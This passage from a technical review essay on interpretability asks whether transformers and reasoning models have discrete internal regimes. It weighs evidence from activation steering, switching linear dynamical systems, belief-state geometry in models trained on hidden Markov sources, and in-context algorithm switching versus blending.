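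A continuous steering signal could have the same effect. This signal could be the average difference between the reasoning model's activations and the base model's, or the next step predicted by a single linear rule fitted to the reasoning model. Researchers could test each in place of the regime-based direction, keeping the layer, timing and length the same, and use a random direction to control for the effect of disturbance alone. If regime-based steering outperformed all of these and the unsteered attempts, the regimes would at least be useful for choosing a direction.

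I wouldn't assume that constant steering would work. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback*, tried it as a baseline for a method that corrects errors in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With constant steering, the model solved 29.0% of MATH-500, against 28.8% without steering. With their full method, which chooses among 142 directions based on the current activation and applies one only when it detects a suspicious change, the model solved 44.0%. Timing and direction evidently matter in that setting. But a steering signal can adapt to the current activation even if the model has no discrete regimes.

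Harrasse and colleagues also used the regimes to choose between partial answers. Their method starts four chains, stops each at a quarter of the token budget, and continues the one with the best score. The score depends partly on how much time the chain has spent in regimes associated with failure. The method then adds fresh chains and picks a final answer. It beat self-consistency, a majority vote over several answers, in 11 of 12 settings, and the average gain over all 12 was 4.5 points. Only three of the gains exceeded the standard deviations of both methods, although so many results in the same direction are unlikely to be luck. The largest gain, 12.5 points, came from a set of 21 problems.

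That is useful if it holds up, but the score combines regime information with a separate quality measure based on the encoder, and no comparison isolates the regimes' contribution. A linear classifier trained on the same activations to predict correctness might choose equally good chains without using discrete states.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in at least four ways, and changing one at a time on the same reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B would show which differences matter. The entries for the first study's encoder and time unit are inferences from its analyses of PCA and token types.

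| Difference | Gupta and Kumar | Harrasse and colleagues | Run that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | PCA | CEBRA | Fit both encoders to the same sentence-final activations at layer 16 |
| Layer | 16 | 22 and 31 for Llama | Repeat one complete analysis at layers 16, 22 and 31 |
| Time unit | Token | Sentence | Keep PCA and layer 16, and use only the last token of each sentence |
| Target | Match with labelled phases | Prediction of the next vector | Compute both scores for both fitted models, with the same phase labels |

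The time unit seems to me the most likely explanation. The last token of a sentence is usually a punctuation mark, so sampling only there removes most of the variation in token type that Gupta and Kumar found in their states, along with any change within a sentence. Harrasse and colleagues report that averaging over all the tokens of a sentence gave weaker regimes and worse predictions. If a regime covered the whole sentence, averaging might have made it clearer by reducing noise. Part of the structure at the last token may therefore come from that token's role in summarizing the sentence.

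There is also some evidence for the encoder. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) describes RET, a method that learns a small set of states from activations without phase labels. On mathematical reasoning, these states lasted for several tokens and changed at points that made sense to a reader, while other clusterings mostly followed individual words and switched at seemingly arbitrary places. Much of this evidence consists of example reasoning chains and a coarse score from a language model. Still, it suggests that one way of compressing the activations can mostly reflect token types while another reflects something closer to phases.

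The target could explain the conflict even if the facts are not in dispute. A switching model can predict slightly better than a linear one even when its states are unrelated to the labels. We could find out whether that happened here only from the last run in the table.

None of these runs includes a continuous alternative, and for that researchers need a model that can blend rules as well as switch between them. A decomposed linear dynamical system does this:

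$$x_{t+1} = \sum_k c_k(t)\, A_k x_t$$

In an SLDS, one weight $c_k(t)$ is 1 at each step and the rest are 0. Here, several rules can be active at once and their weights can change gradually. If the weights fitted to reasoning chains mostly jumped between a few fixed combinations, that would support the idea of discrete phases. Weights spread over intermediate values would be evidence against it.

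The two models can reveal different aspects of the same data. *Probabilistic Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems for Robust Discovery of Latent Neural Dynamics* (2024) compares them on neural recordings from a reaching task. The SLDS correctly separated preparation from movement but produced nearly the same pattern for every direction of reach. The blended model's weights changed smoothly with direction but didn't separate preparation from movement, which the paper attributes to a limited inference procedure. An analysis of reasoning that used only one of these models could easily attribute to the transformer a pattern that came from the choice of model.

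### Monitoring methods that assume phases

Some researchers assume phases for practical reasons. In *Reasoning as a Dynamical System*, Abbas uses a switching linear dynamical system (SLDS) with three modes (normal, insight and backtrack) to estimate whether a chain of reasoning will succeed. Its input is a score for each reasoning step from a separate model, called a process reward model. A particle filter tracks many candidate mode sequences, gives more weight to those that predicted the latest score well, and computes the continuous part of the state exactly for each sequence.

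On GSM8K, the method ranked successful chains above unsuccessful ones 85% of the time, about as well as strong alternatives. Its probabilities were much better calibrated, with an average error of 0.111, compared with 0.305 and 0.311 for the two methods that ranked chains best. The modes describe a sequence of scores from another model, so they aren't evidence about the reasoning model's internals. A filter with one mode might be equally well calibrated, since it would also turn noisy scores into probabilities.

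Gupta and Kumar's error-correction method monitors activations inside the model, but its "phase shift" is a jump between two tokens, not the start of a lasting phase. The method registers a shift when the activation at layer 16 points in nearly the opposite direction from the one at the previous token, and intervenes only if a prediction read from that layer is also uncertain. The shift is also a weak sign of error. When the detector flagged a problem, the model's answer was wrong 78% of the time, but the unassisted model got 71% of MATH-500 wrong.

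*Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) defines phases by relative position within a reasoning chain. It divides each chain into a fixed number of slots and assigns every step to the nearest one, so that researchers can compare long and short answers to the same question. Any chain would have phases in this sense, even one whose activations drifted at a constant rate.

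The point at which a model settles on its answer is a more promising boundary. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) measured the probability that several families of reasoning models gave each possible answer after every step. The models typically made a series of temporary guesses and then settled on one answer with high confidence, often within a single step and well before they stopped reasoning. The remaining steps left that answer's probability unchanged. Classifiers could identify these stages from the activations, including on new tasks, and stopping at the boundary shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

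This boundary is a better target for a switching model than labels such as "planning" because it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the text. But it doesn't necessarily mark a change in how the model computes, since evidence for an answer can build up gradually until it crosses a threshold at one step. To test for such a change, researchers could align many chains at the boundary and compare the model's Jacobians just before and just after it, with equally spaced steps elsewhere in the chain as a control.

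## What forms inside a transformer when its data come from hidden discrete states?

Researchers who found regimes in written reasoning had nothing to check them against, because nobody knows which hidden states, if any, produced the text. With synthetic data, an experimenter can write a small HMM, train a transformer on its output, and compare the transformer's activations with the HMM's known states and switching probabilities. If discrete states in the data reliably produce discrete regimes in the model, those regimes should be easiest to see in these experiments.

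### What an ideal predictor keeps track of

Suppose a source has two hidden states, "words" and "sums", and emits a letter or a digit at each step. It emits a digit 80% of the time in the sums state and 20% of the time in the words state. After each symbol, it switches states with probability 0.1. A reader sees only the symbols.

Let $p$ be the reader's probability, just before a symbol arrives, that the source is in the sums state. It starts at 0.5. If the symbol is a digit, Bayes' rule gives

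$$q = \frac{0.8\,p}{0.8\,p + 0.2\,(1-p)} = \frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.1} = 0.8$$

The source may then switch, so the probability before the next symbol is

$$p' = 0.9\,q + 0.1\,(1-q) = 0.74$$

Here is how the numbers develop if the source emits two digits and then a letter:

| Symbol just seen | Probability of "sums" after seeing it | Probability of "sums" before the next symbol | Predicted chance of a digit next |
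|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.50 | 50% |
| Digit | 0.80 | 0.74 | 64% |
| Digit | 0.92 | 0.84 | 70% |
| Letter | 0.56 | 0.55 | 53% |

The reader's probabilities for the hidden states are called the belief state. The source is always in one of its two states, but the belief can take a vast number of values between certainty in one and certainty in the other. Before each new symbol, $p$ lies between about 0.13 and 0.87. Even an endless run of digits can't push $p$ above that range, because the source might just have switched.

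Rounding the belief to the likelier state would make predictions worse. In the last row of the table, the right forecast for a digit is 53%. Rounding 0.55 up to 1 would change the forecast to 80% and raise the average loss by 0.19 nats. Training a model to predict the next symbol therefore pushes it toward graded probabilities, even though the source's hidden states are discrete.

How graded the beliefs are depends on how much the symbols reveal about the state. If each state emitted its own symbol 99% of the time, a single digit would nearly identify the state that emitted it, and $p$ would usually be near 0.1 or 0.9. The same two states with the same switching probabilities can therefore produce either two clusters of beliefs or a broad spread.

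The ideal reader also applies one formula throughout. When a digit arrives, raising $p$ by 0.01 raises the next value by about 0.017 if $p$ is at the bottom of its range, but by only 0.002 if it is at the top. As with the curve $x_{t+1} = x_t^2$, an SLDS could easily fit this one formula with several linear pieces, and each piece would appear as a separate regime.

### Belief states in trained transformers

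For a source with any number of hidden states, the update is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\eta$ is a row of probabilities, one per hidden state. Entry $(i,j)$ of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that a source in state $i$ emits symbol $x$ and moves to state $j$. Multiplying by the column of ones, $\mathbf{1}$, adds up the entries, so the division makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

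Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether trained transformers contain these probabilities. One of their sources, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. Its possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle, and each corner of the triangle represents certainty about one hidden state. The researchers trained a transformer on Mess3 sequences and fitted a linear map from its final residual stream, a vector of 64 numbers, to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. A map fitted on only 20% of the data also reproduced it on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled which belief was paired with which activation, the mapped activations collapsed to a point.

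When the data came from a source with three discrete states, the model's activations spread over a continuous-looking shape instead of gathering at three points. Discrete states in the source therefore need not produce discrete regimes in the model.

Some sources allow only a limited number of beliefs, but that number needn't match the number of hidden states. A source that endlessly repeats 0, 1 and a random bit has three hidden states, but a reader who doesn't know where in the cycle they started can hold seven different beliefs. Another source in the experiment, called RRXOR, has five hidden states and 36 possible beliefs. An analyst who took 36 clean clusters in a model's activations for 36 modes would be counting beliefs about a process with only five hidden states.

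The transformer trained on RRXOR also retained more information than it needed for its next prediction. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between the correct beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$), but matched distances between the correct next-symbol probabilities much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$). The linear map worked only when it took all layers as input at once. Most searches for regimes use a single layer, so they would have missed much of the structure here.

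These results show that the beliefs are present in the activations. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the model uses them or updates them by anything like Bayes' rule.

Natural text presumably has many hidden variables at once, such as topic, tone and grammatical position. According to *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026), the follow-up paper *Transformers Learn Factored Representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) found that transformers trained on several hidden processes at once represent a separate probability distribution over the states of each process, in nearly perpendicular parts of the activation space. Even if each distribution were concentrated on one state, together they would not form a single global mode.

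### Sources that mix several generators

A document usually has one author, one language and one genre throughout. These discrete properties persist, so they resemble modes more than rapidly switching states do. Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026), in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, studied a simple version in which one of several generators produces each entire sequence.

For example, suppose one coin lands heads 60% of the time and another 40%, and someone secretly picks one and keeps flipping it. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first coin by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After seven heads in ten flips, the probability of the first coin is about 84%. After 60 heads in 100 flips, it is 99.97%. The probability takes intermediate values before it gets close to 100%.

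If the generators have hidden states of their own, an ideal predictor needs to infer both which generator is active and what state it is in. For two generators, A and B, its full belief is

$$\eta = (w_A\,\eta_A,\; w_B\,\eta_B), \qquad w_A + w_B = 1$$

where $\eta_A$ contains the probabilities of A's states on the assumption that A is active, and $w_A$ is the probability that A is active. As the evidence for A accumulates, A's part of the belief grows and B's shrinks toward zero.

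Ray and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on sequences from two generators, both versions of Mess3 that use the same three symbols, so no single symbol identifies the source. A linear map recovered all six probabilities from the activations on new sequences with an $R^2$ of about 0.985, versus about 0.45 for an untrained network. The parts of the activation geometry corresponding to the two generators grew and shrank as predicted. The researchers note that this geometry forms most cleanly when the network starts with small weights, and that a model could store the same information differently, for example with the generator probabilities in a separate place.

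An analyst who sampled this model's activations only after long, unambiguous sequences might well find two groups with little between them. Activations from early positions, or from sequences that both generators are equally likely to produce, would fill the gap. Clear clusters for code and prose may likewise reflect only how much evidence the preceding text provides.

The ideal predictor doesn't switch procedures either. When a symbol arrives, it updates its beliefs about A's states and B's states in parallel, using a separate matrix for each, and the weights determine how much each contributes to the prediction. A linear map shows only what a trained transformer's activations contain, so the transformer might compute its predictions differently. But a predictor can become confident about the source without changing how it computes.

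### Can four clusters stand in for the belief?

Even if activations vary continuously, a few discrete states might describe them well enough to be useful. Abdullah X (2026) tested this in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, using small transformers with two layers and 64-number activations. Every data source had four hidden states, six symbols and the same probabilities of switching between states. The sources differed only in how much the symbols revealed about the hidden state. In the easy version, the first state emitted its most likely symbol 78% of the time. This fell to 45% in the medium version and 24% in the hard one, where the states were difficult to tell apart. X trained 15 models, five on each version, and stopped each one once its validation loss was within 0.02 nats per symbol of the ideal predictor's.

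X then sorted the activations after the second layer into four clusters with k-means, matched the clusters to the hidden states using the true labels, and held this assignment fixed. On new sequences, X counted how often each cluster followed each other cluster and compared the results with the true switching probabilities. The error is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures in nats how far one probability distribution is from another. A perfect match scores 0, and a guess that every state is equally likely to come next scores 0.367.

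| Error in the recovered switching probabilities | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained transformer | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Trained transformer, cluster labels shuffled | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |

In the easy case, a network with random weights (middle row) did about as well as the trained one, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. This is probably because an untrained transformer still passes the latest symbol through to its activations, and in the easy case that symbol nearly identifies the state that emitted it, so the clusters reflect the discreteness of the input. Without the untrained network, the result would have looked like a clear success. Studies of regimes in language models rarely include this comparison, and this result suggests that they should.

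Training did lower the error in the medium case, by 0.049 on average and for all five random seeds. This is the best evidence in the study that learning created some of the state-like structure. Even so, the recovered probabilities were far from the true ones.

In the hard case, recovery failed completely, although the source was just as discrete. X suggests that these models may have a smoother representation without four reusable regions. An ideal predictor would also have such a representation, because the symbols give so little information about the current state. Its best guess about that state is right 38% of the time, compared with about 37% for always guessing the most common state.

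The transformers trained on the hard version may have failed because they never learned to track the hidden state. By my calculation from the published probabilities, knowing that state exactly would improve predictions by only about 0.019 nats per symbol, so a model that ignored the sequence and always predicted the overall symbol frequencies would already have met the 0.02-nat stopping rule. This possibility makes their failure weak evidence about how a well-trained model would represent the state.

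Linear maps recovered the correct beliefs from trained activations with an $R^2$ of 0.925, 0.849 and 0.777 in the three versions, but did about equally well on an untrained network. A linear map given only the last four symbols did as well or better. Ray and colleagues found that their untrained network did far worse than their trained one. The results here don't undermine that finding, because their task required evidence from many symbols, whereas a short window was nearly enough for X's sources.

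### Swapping and forcing the states

X also swapped activations between sequences, either within a cluster or across clusters, and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In state forcing, it replaced the activation at position 12 with the centre of a cluster and measured how far the output was from the symbol probabilities of the corresponding hidden state. All the figures are KL divergences in nats.

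| Intervention | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap within the same cluster | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Swap from a different cluster | 0.236 | 0.080 | 0.003 |
| Gap between the two kinds of swap | 0.227 | 0.072 | 0.002 |
| State forcing: no change to the activation | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.039 |
| State forcing: centre of the right cluster | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| State forcing: centre of a wrong cluster | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.023 |

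In the easy and medium versions, the clusters clearly capture something that affects the output. Swaps between clusters change the output far more than swaps within them, and forcing works only with the right centre. In the hard version, the right and wrong centres have almost the same effect.

The gap between the swaps would shrink in the hard version even if the model had perfectly sharp states, because the states lead to such similar symbols. Moving from certainty about the first state to certainty about the second changes the ideal output by about 2.5 nats in the easy version and 0.07 in the hard one. That is a 36-fold drop, while the measured gap drops roughly 110-fold. Much of the decline therefore comes from the source rather than from how the model represents it.

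A large difference between the effects of swaps within and between clusters isn't evidence of discrete states either. Suppose an activation varied evenly along a line, and the effect of a swap grew with the square of the distance moved, as KL divergence does for small changes. If we cut the line into four equal pieces, swaps between pieces would have 21 times the average effect of swaps within a piece, even though the line has no gaps. The measured ratio is 27 in the easy version, which is not much higher, and it is lower in the other versions. A better comparison would match the two kinds of swap by distance, to see whether crossing a cluster border has any extra effect.

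In the easy version, forcing the right state still left the output 0.323 nats from its target, as we would expect if the clusters contain graded beliefs. Even in this version, an ideal predictor identifies the upcoming state only 56% of the time, so the centre of a cluster is an average over uncertain beliefs rather than certainty about one state.

The overall pattern was the same in 15 more models that X trained on sources with different, more cyclical switching probabilities. Recovery again weakened from the easy version to the medium one and failed in the hard one. Replacing the raw activations with features from a sparse autoencoder did not improve recovery in any version.

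X gave k-means the correct number of states and used the true labels to match clusters to states. It intervened at only one layer and one position, in very small models. X says its results do not support literal discrete states inside the transformers, and it makes no claim about models trained on natural language.

### A hidden variable in natural-looking text

Jerpelea's experiment uses data closer to ordinary language. The language model Gemma-2-2B generated 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea added one of eight vectors to its residual stream at each token. The vectors came from unrelated features of a sparse autoencoder. The active vector followed a Markov chain arranged in a ring, staying the same for about 20 tokens on average before switching to one of its two neighbours. The resulting documents look like normal text, but a persistent discrete variable influenced how they were generated.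 Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on them.

A linear map from the new model's activations recovered the ideal beliefs about the hidden variable with an $R^2$ of 0.49. The most likely state according to this map was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer that knew the chain and the teacher's exact probabilities. Even the ideal observer is often uncertain because each token provides only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence, so a typical 20-token stretch provides one to two nats. Identifying one of eight equally likely states takes about 2.1 nats, so the source often changes state before an ideal observer can be sure which state it was in.

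Most of the model's success came from recognising the eight kinds of text. A second model, trained on documents where the variable could jump to any other state, reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the same test. Knowing the ring made a difference only after the first switch in a document, when the previous state helps to predict the next. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state before any switch and found that the eight averages partly preserved the order of the ring, which ranked first among the 2,520 possible orders. The averages don't show whether individual activations form eight groups or lie between them, so this model would be a good subject for a density test.

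### Hidden states inferred from a prompt

Pretrained language models can track hidden states without extra training. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models of up to 9 billion parameters on prompts of 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q", generated by 40 HMMs. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear maps recovered the belief states with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the source and the model.

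The researchers then calculated the activation that would correspond to a different belief and substituted it at the last ten positions. When they did this in the final third of the layers, the output moved toward the prediction implied by the new belief, and was often about as accurate as the unmodified model's predictions from its own belief. Substituting a random belief did not have this effect. The new beliefs came from other sequences generated by the same HMM, so they presumably included many uncertain ones. A model that could represent only a few discrete beliefs should have predicted less accurately from those.

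This evidence has limits. The researchers chose sources with low randomness and distinctive belief patterns. The correct next-letter probabilities are a linear function of the belief, so intervening on the belief also changes them, and that change alone could explain the effect on the output. The results are also averages, so they don't show how the output changes as a belief moves gradually from one value to another.

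In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked which procedure the models use to make these predictions. They tested 12 models on 75 HMMs, each with four hidden states, and compared the predictions with those of several known algorithms. None of these algorithms matched the models across all HMMs and prompt lengths.

They then intervened on one model, Qwen3-1.7B, using quantities that different algorithms would compute. The most effective were those of a "soft n-gram" method, which predicts from a short window of recent symbols and adjusts its weights as it reads. The results for a simpler bigram method, which uses only the latest symbol, depended on the source. Its predictions could be read from the activations both when the source switched slowly and had noisy symbols and when it switched quickly and had clear ones. Changing those predictions had almost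 no effect in the slow, noisy case, but steered the output nearly as well as changing the correct belief did in the fast, clear one.

Dai and colleagues conclude that the model uses different representations for different kinds of source. The two cases are very different, so this result doesn't establish that the model has distinct modes. A model could instead shift gradually from relying on one representation to relying on the other as symbols become noisier. Testing this would require intermediate sources. The next section covers the separate question of whether transformers switch between algorithms on a single task.

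The two studies seem to disagree about whether the models approximate ideal inference, but their measurements are closer than their conclusions. Balcells and colleagues conclude that the models do, while Dai and colleagues describe a short-window approximation. Yet Balcells and colleagues also found that, for a typical source, their main model's output was about as accurate as a predictor that uses only the last three to five symbols, even though the model's activations contained more information than such a predictor uses. Both studies also describe quantities that vary by degree, either beliefs about hidden states or weighted sums over recent symbols.

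Dai and colleagues warn that information can be present in an activation without affecting what the model does next, a caveat that applies to every result based on reading activations. When the source was slow and noisy, the correct belief was easy to read in the first few layers of Qwen3-1.7B, but replacing the entire activation at one position in those layers failed to steer the output. In OLMo-2-1B, the belief was also readable, but interventions failed entirely.

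### When the source changes partway

A transformer is perhaps most likely to change suddenly when the source of its data changes suddenly in the middle of a sequence. For *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-style transformers on sequences of 30 number pairs. One linear rule related the inputs to the outputs up to some point in the sequence, and another rule applied after it. The "regimes" in the title are these rules that generate the data, not states of the model. The change came at a random position from 10 to 20 in training and always at position 12 in the test.

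If a model had no information about when the rule would change, its error at the change jumped to nearly ten times its level at the start of a sequence, when it had no evidence about the rule. It then took several more examples to recover. A model given the exact position of the change in advance avoided the worst of the jump and could begin learning the new rule at once. The source changed abruptly in both cases, so the slower recovery came from uncertainty about whether and when it had changed.

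The best strategy under that uncertainty is to consider every possible change point $k$ and average the predictions:

$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_k \alpha_k(t)\, m_k(t)$$

Here $m_k(t)$ is the best prediction if the change happened at $k$, and $\alpha_k(t)$ is the probability that it did, given the examples so far. The trained transformer's errors closely followed those of this average. The same was true for sequences from linear dynamical systems, in which each state depends on the one before it.

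This average can change quickly or slowly while the procedure that computes it stays the same. One or two examples shift nearly all the weight to the correct change point if the two rules are very different and the data have little noise, but the shift takes many examples if the rules are similar. A model's output or activations could therefore jump after a change of topic only because the new text clearly belongs to the new topic.

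Dudley and colleagues also prove that a transformer can approximate this average. Their construction uses one attention head for each candidate change point. The proof doesn't show that training produces such a transformer, and their experiments compare only predictions. A model with discrete internal states could make similar errors on average if it switched to the new rule at different times in different sequences. To rule that out, researchers would need to check whether the activations pass through intermediate states within individual sequences.

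## Do transformers switch between different algorithms?

A transformer has modes in the strongest sense if it follows different algorithms for different inputs. Researchers have found several tasks that transformers solve by clearly distinct algorithms, but much of this evidence compares one trained model with another. Finding that two models learned different algorithms doesn't show that either model switches between them from one prompt to the next.

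A single formula covers both possibilities. Let $A_k(x)$ be the answer that algorithm $k$ gives to input $x$, and suppose a model's answer is a weighted average of these:

$$f(x) = \sum_k g_k(x)\,A_k(x)$$

If the weights $g_k$ are the same for every input after training, the model has only one way of working, even if training changed them a great deal. If the weights depend on the input, the model switches between algorithms when they are almost always near 0 or 1, and blends them when they often take intermediate values.

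### Algorithms that replace each other during training

The clearest examples of distinct algorithms come from in-context learning, in which a model learns a pattern from its prompt without its weights changing. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols, with each sequence generated by one of $K$ Markov chains.

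A model can predict such a sequence by counting how often each symbol has appeared, or by counting which symbols have followed the current one. After A B A B A, the first method favours A, which makes up three of the five symbols, while the second favours B, which has followed every earlier A. Both methods work on any chain, so the researchers call them generalizing. A memorizing model uses one of these counts only to identify which of the $K$ training chains produced the sequence, then predicts from that chain's stored probabilities. Each kind of count can be used in either way, which gives four algorithms.

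Nearly all the models began by counting single symbols. With fewer than about 94 training chains, they then memorized the chains. With more, they abruptly switched to counting pairs. Models trained on up to roughly 7,000 chains (an extrapolated figure) would eventually switch again, to memorization. Near the lower threshold, models switched to counting pairs either fully or not at all. Of 64 models that differed only in random seed, some learned to count pairs early, and others still hadn't after 50,000 training steps.

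These algorithms use different circuits. To count pairs, the second attention layer finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and copies what followed them. To memorize, it averages over the whole sequence, forming a "task vector" that identifies the chain. Near the lower threshold, which circuit the model uses depends on which it learns faster during training. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the pair-counting circuit, the threshold roughly doubled.

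All of this discreteness lies between models, or between stages of one model's training. A fully trained pair-counting model counts pairs on every sequence.

The memorizing models look more like they switch, because their predictions depend on which chain they identify. When Gibson and colleagues replaced the task vector from one chain's sequence with that from another's, the model predicted according to the second chain. But it followed the same procedure with different stored numbers. The task vector is also an average over all neighbouring pairs of symbols so far:

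$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$$

where $\lambda$ is the vector that the first layer computes for a pair. If a sequence changed chains after 100 pairs, the new chain would contribute only 20% of the average after another 25. The task vector would have to pass through intermediate values, so any abrupt change would have to come from the layer that reads it. Gibson and colleagues didn't test this, because each of their sequences came from a single chain.

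Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe the replacement of one algorithm by another with an explicit blend. They studied three tasks, including linear regression, and modelled a transformer's prediction as a memorizing predictor with weight $w$ plus a generalizing predictor with weight $1-w$, where

$$w = \text{sigmoid}\big(\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - C(D)\big)$$

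Here $N$ is the amount of training and $D$ is the number of different tasks in the training data. $\Delta L$ measures how much better memorizing fits those data, and $C$ penalizes memorizing for being more complex. The researchers fitted only three free parameters per setting, and the formula explained 97% of the variance in predictions on linear regression.

Nothing inside the sigmoid depends on the prompt, so under this formula a network at the crossover, where $w = 0.5$, mixes the two predictors equally on every prompt. The change from one predictor to the other can be rapid, but it happens as training proceeds or as $D$ varies between models. The good fit doesn't completely rule out weights that vary between prompts, since such variation would be hard to detect where the two predictors nearly agree.

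### Two ways to keep track of a shuffle

Models trained on the same data can also learn different algorithms. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to read a list of shuffles of three or five objects and report the arrangement after each shuffle. The models consistently learned one of two mechanisms.

In the associative mechanism, an early layer combines each shuffle with the one before it, the next layer combines these pairs into fours, and so on. Seven such layers are enough for 100 shuffles, because $2^7 = 128$. The other mechanism first computes whether the final arrangement is even or odd. It can do this by adding up swaps, since every shuffle is equivalent to an even or odd number of them. This rules out 60 of the 120 possible arrangements of five objects, and an associative process then determines which of the remaining 60 is correct.

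Li and colleagues distinguished the mechanisms by where information about the answer appeared in the activations and which activations affected the output when swapped. They caution that matching an algorithm's signatures is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses it. Still, the models fell into two broad groups, and models that differed only in the order of their training data sometimes fell into different ones. Training a model first to predict whether the arrangement was even or odd made it more likely to learn the shortcut.

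The shortcut models use both a heuristic and a full calculation on every sequence, rather than alternating between them. As sequences get longer, the models still correctly identify whether the arrangement is even or odd at lengths where they no longer get the arrangement itself right. Someone who saw only the answers might conclude that the model had entered a "heuristic mode" on long inputs, when one of its two components had stopped working.

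### One model and six kinds of data

To test whether a single model switches algorithms, researchers need to keep the model fixed and vary the input. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Grounding latent algorithm routing in transformer reasoning*, trained ordinary dense transformers with 44 million to 612 million parameters on regression problems. Each prompt contained 32 worked examples, each pairing 24 numbers with an answer, followed by a new set of numbers whose answer the model had to predict.

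The examples came from six data regimes, each suited to one of four standard solvers. Ridge regression fits a linear rule and shrinks all its coefficients towards zero. Lasso sets many coefficients to exactly zero, which helps when only a few of the 24 numbers matter. Huber regression limits the influence of outliers, and nearest neighbours predicts from the most similar examples instead of a global rule. The models never saw labels for the regimes, and the prompt formatting was unrelated to the regimes.

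The results for the 167-million-parameter model show that it adapts to the data. Lower errors are better.

| Data regime | Suited solver | Error of suited solver | Error of best other solver | Error of transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few of the numbers matter | Lasso | 0.149 | 0.301 | 0.158 |
| Most of the numbers matter | Ridge | 0.149 | 0.257 | 0.194 |
| Clean data | Ridge | 0.156 | 0.182 | 0.172 |
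| Outliers | Huber | 0.162 | 0.315 | 0.206 |
| Same rule everywhere | Ridge | 0.164 | 0.238 | 0.186 |
| Different local rules | Nearest neighbours | 0.151 | 0.274 | 0.176 |

The transformer came second in every row, behind only the solver suited to that regime. Using any one of the four solvers throughout could not produce this result, so the model must respond to the statistics of the examples.

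Zhang and Ma also report that the model closed 64% of the gap between the best single solver and a perfect router, which always picks the solver suited to the problem. This figure may be unreliable because the published errors for the perfect router are inconsistent. The average is 0.150 in the main results but 0.161 in the breakdown by regime. In the second row of the table, the perfect router has an error of 0.180, although it should pick ridge, which has an error of 0.149.

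To identify the algorithm behind an answer, the researchers found the solver whose answer was closest. The closest solver stayed the same in 93.7% of cases when they changed only the formatting or wording of a prompt. When they changed the regime, the closest solver changed as expected in 81.4% of cases. The model was evidently not just reacting to the prompt's style.

But this measure assigns every answer to one solver, just as k-means assigns every point to a cluster. If ridge gives 2.0, lasso gives 3.0 and the transformer gives 2.4, the measure labels the answer ridge. The labels would be discrete even if every answer were a blend of solvers.

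### Switching or blending?

Comparing transformers' errors with those of simpler methods doesn't establish whether transformers switch between algorithms. A blend of the four solvers with weights that depended on the prompt had an average error of 0.184, and a router trained to pick a single solver had 0.176. The 167-million-parameter transformer fell between them at 0.182, while the 306-million- and 612-million-parameter models did better than both, at 0.167 and 0.162. The larger models could have done better by switching more cleanly, estimating the blending weights more accurately, or using a method other than the four solvers.

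Zhang and Ma prove that a blend with fixed weights must do worse than a perfect router. If each of two solvers is right in its own regime and off by $\Delta$ in the other, an equal mix is off by $\Delta/2$ in both, which gives a squared error of $\Delta^2/4$. They note that the proof doesn't apply if the weights can change with the prompt.

In that case, blending is better than switching when the regime is uncertain, just as graded beliefs predict better than rounded ones. If the examples make one regime likely with probability $p$, giving its solver a weight of $p$ minimises the expected squared error. The expected errors are then

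$$\text{blend: } p(1-p)\,\Delta^2 \qquad \text{switch: } \min(p,\,1-p)\,\Delta^2$$

At $p = 0.7$, the blend's error is $0.21\,\Delta^2$, compared with $0.30\,\Delta^2$ for choosing the likelier solver. As $p$ approaches 1, the best weight also approaches 1, and the two strategies become indistinguishable. Training therefore favours a model that blends on ambiguous prompts and appears to switch on clear ones.

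The results from intermediate data are consistent with this. When Zhang and Ma gradually changed how many of the 24 numbers mattered, the 167-million-parameter model's answers moved smoothly towards lasso-like ones. As they added outliers, its answers moved smoothly from ridge towards Huber. The model showed no sign of a threshold at the boundaries between the training regimes.

As with the transformers that Dudley and colleagues trained, a smooth average could hide abrupt switches in individual cases. To check this, researchers could calculate where each answer lies between the two solvers' answers:

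$$s = \frac{f - A_{\text{ridge}}}{A_{\text{Huber}} - A_{\text{ridge}}}$$

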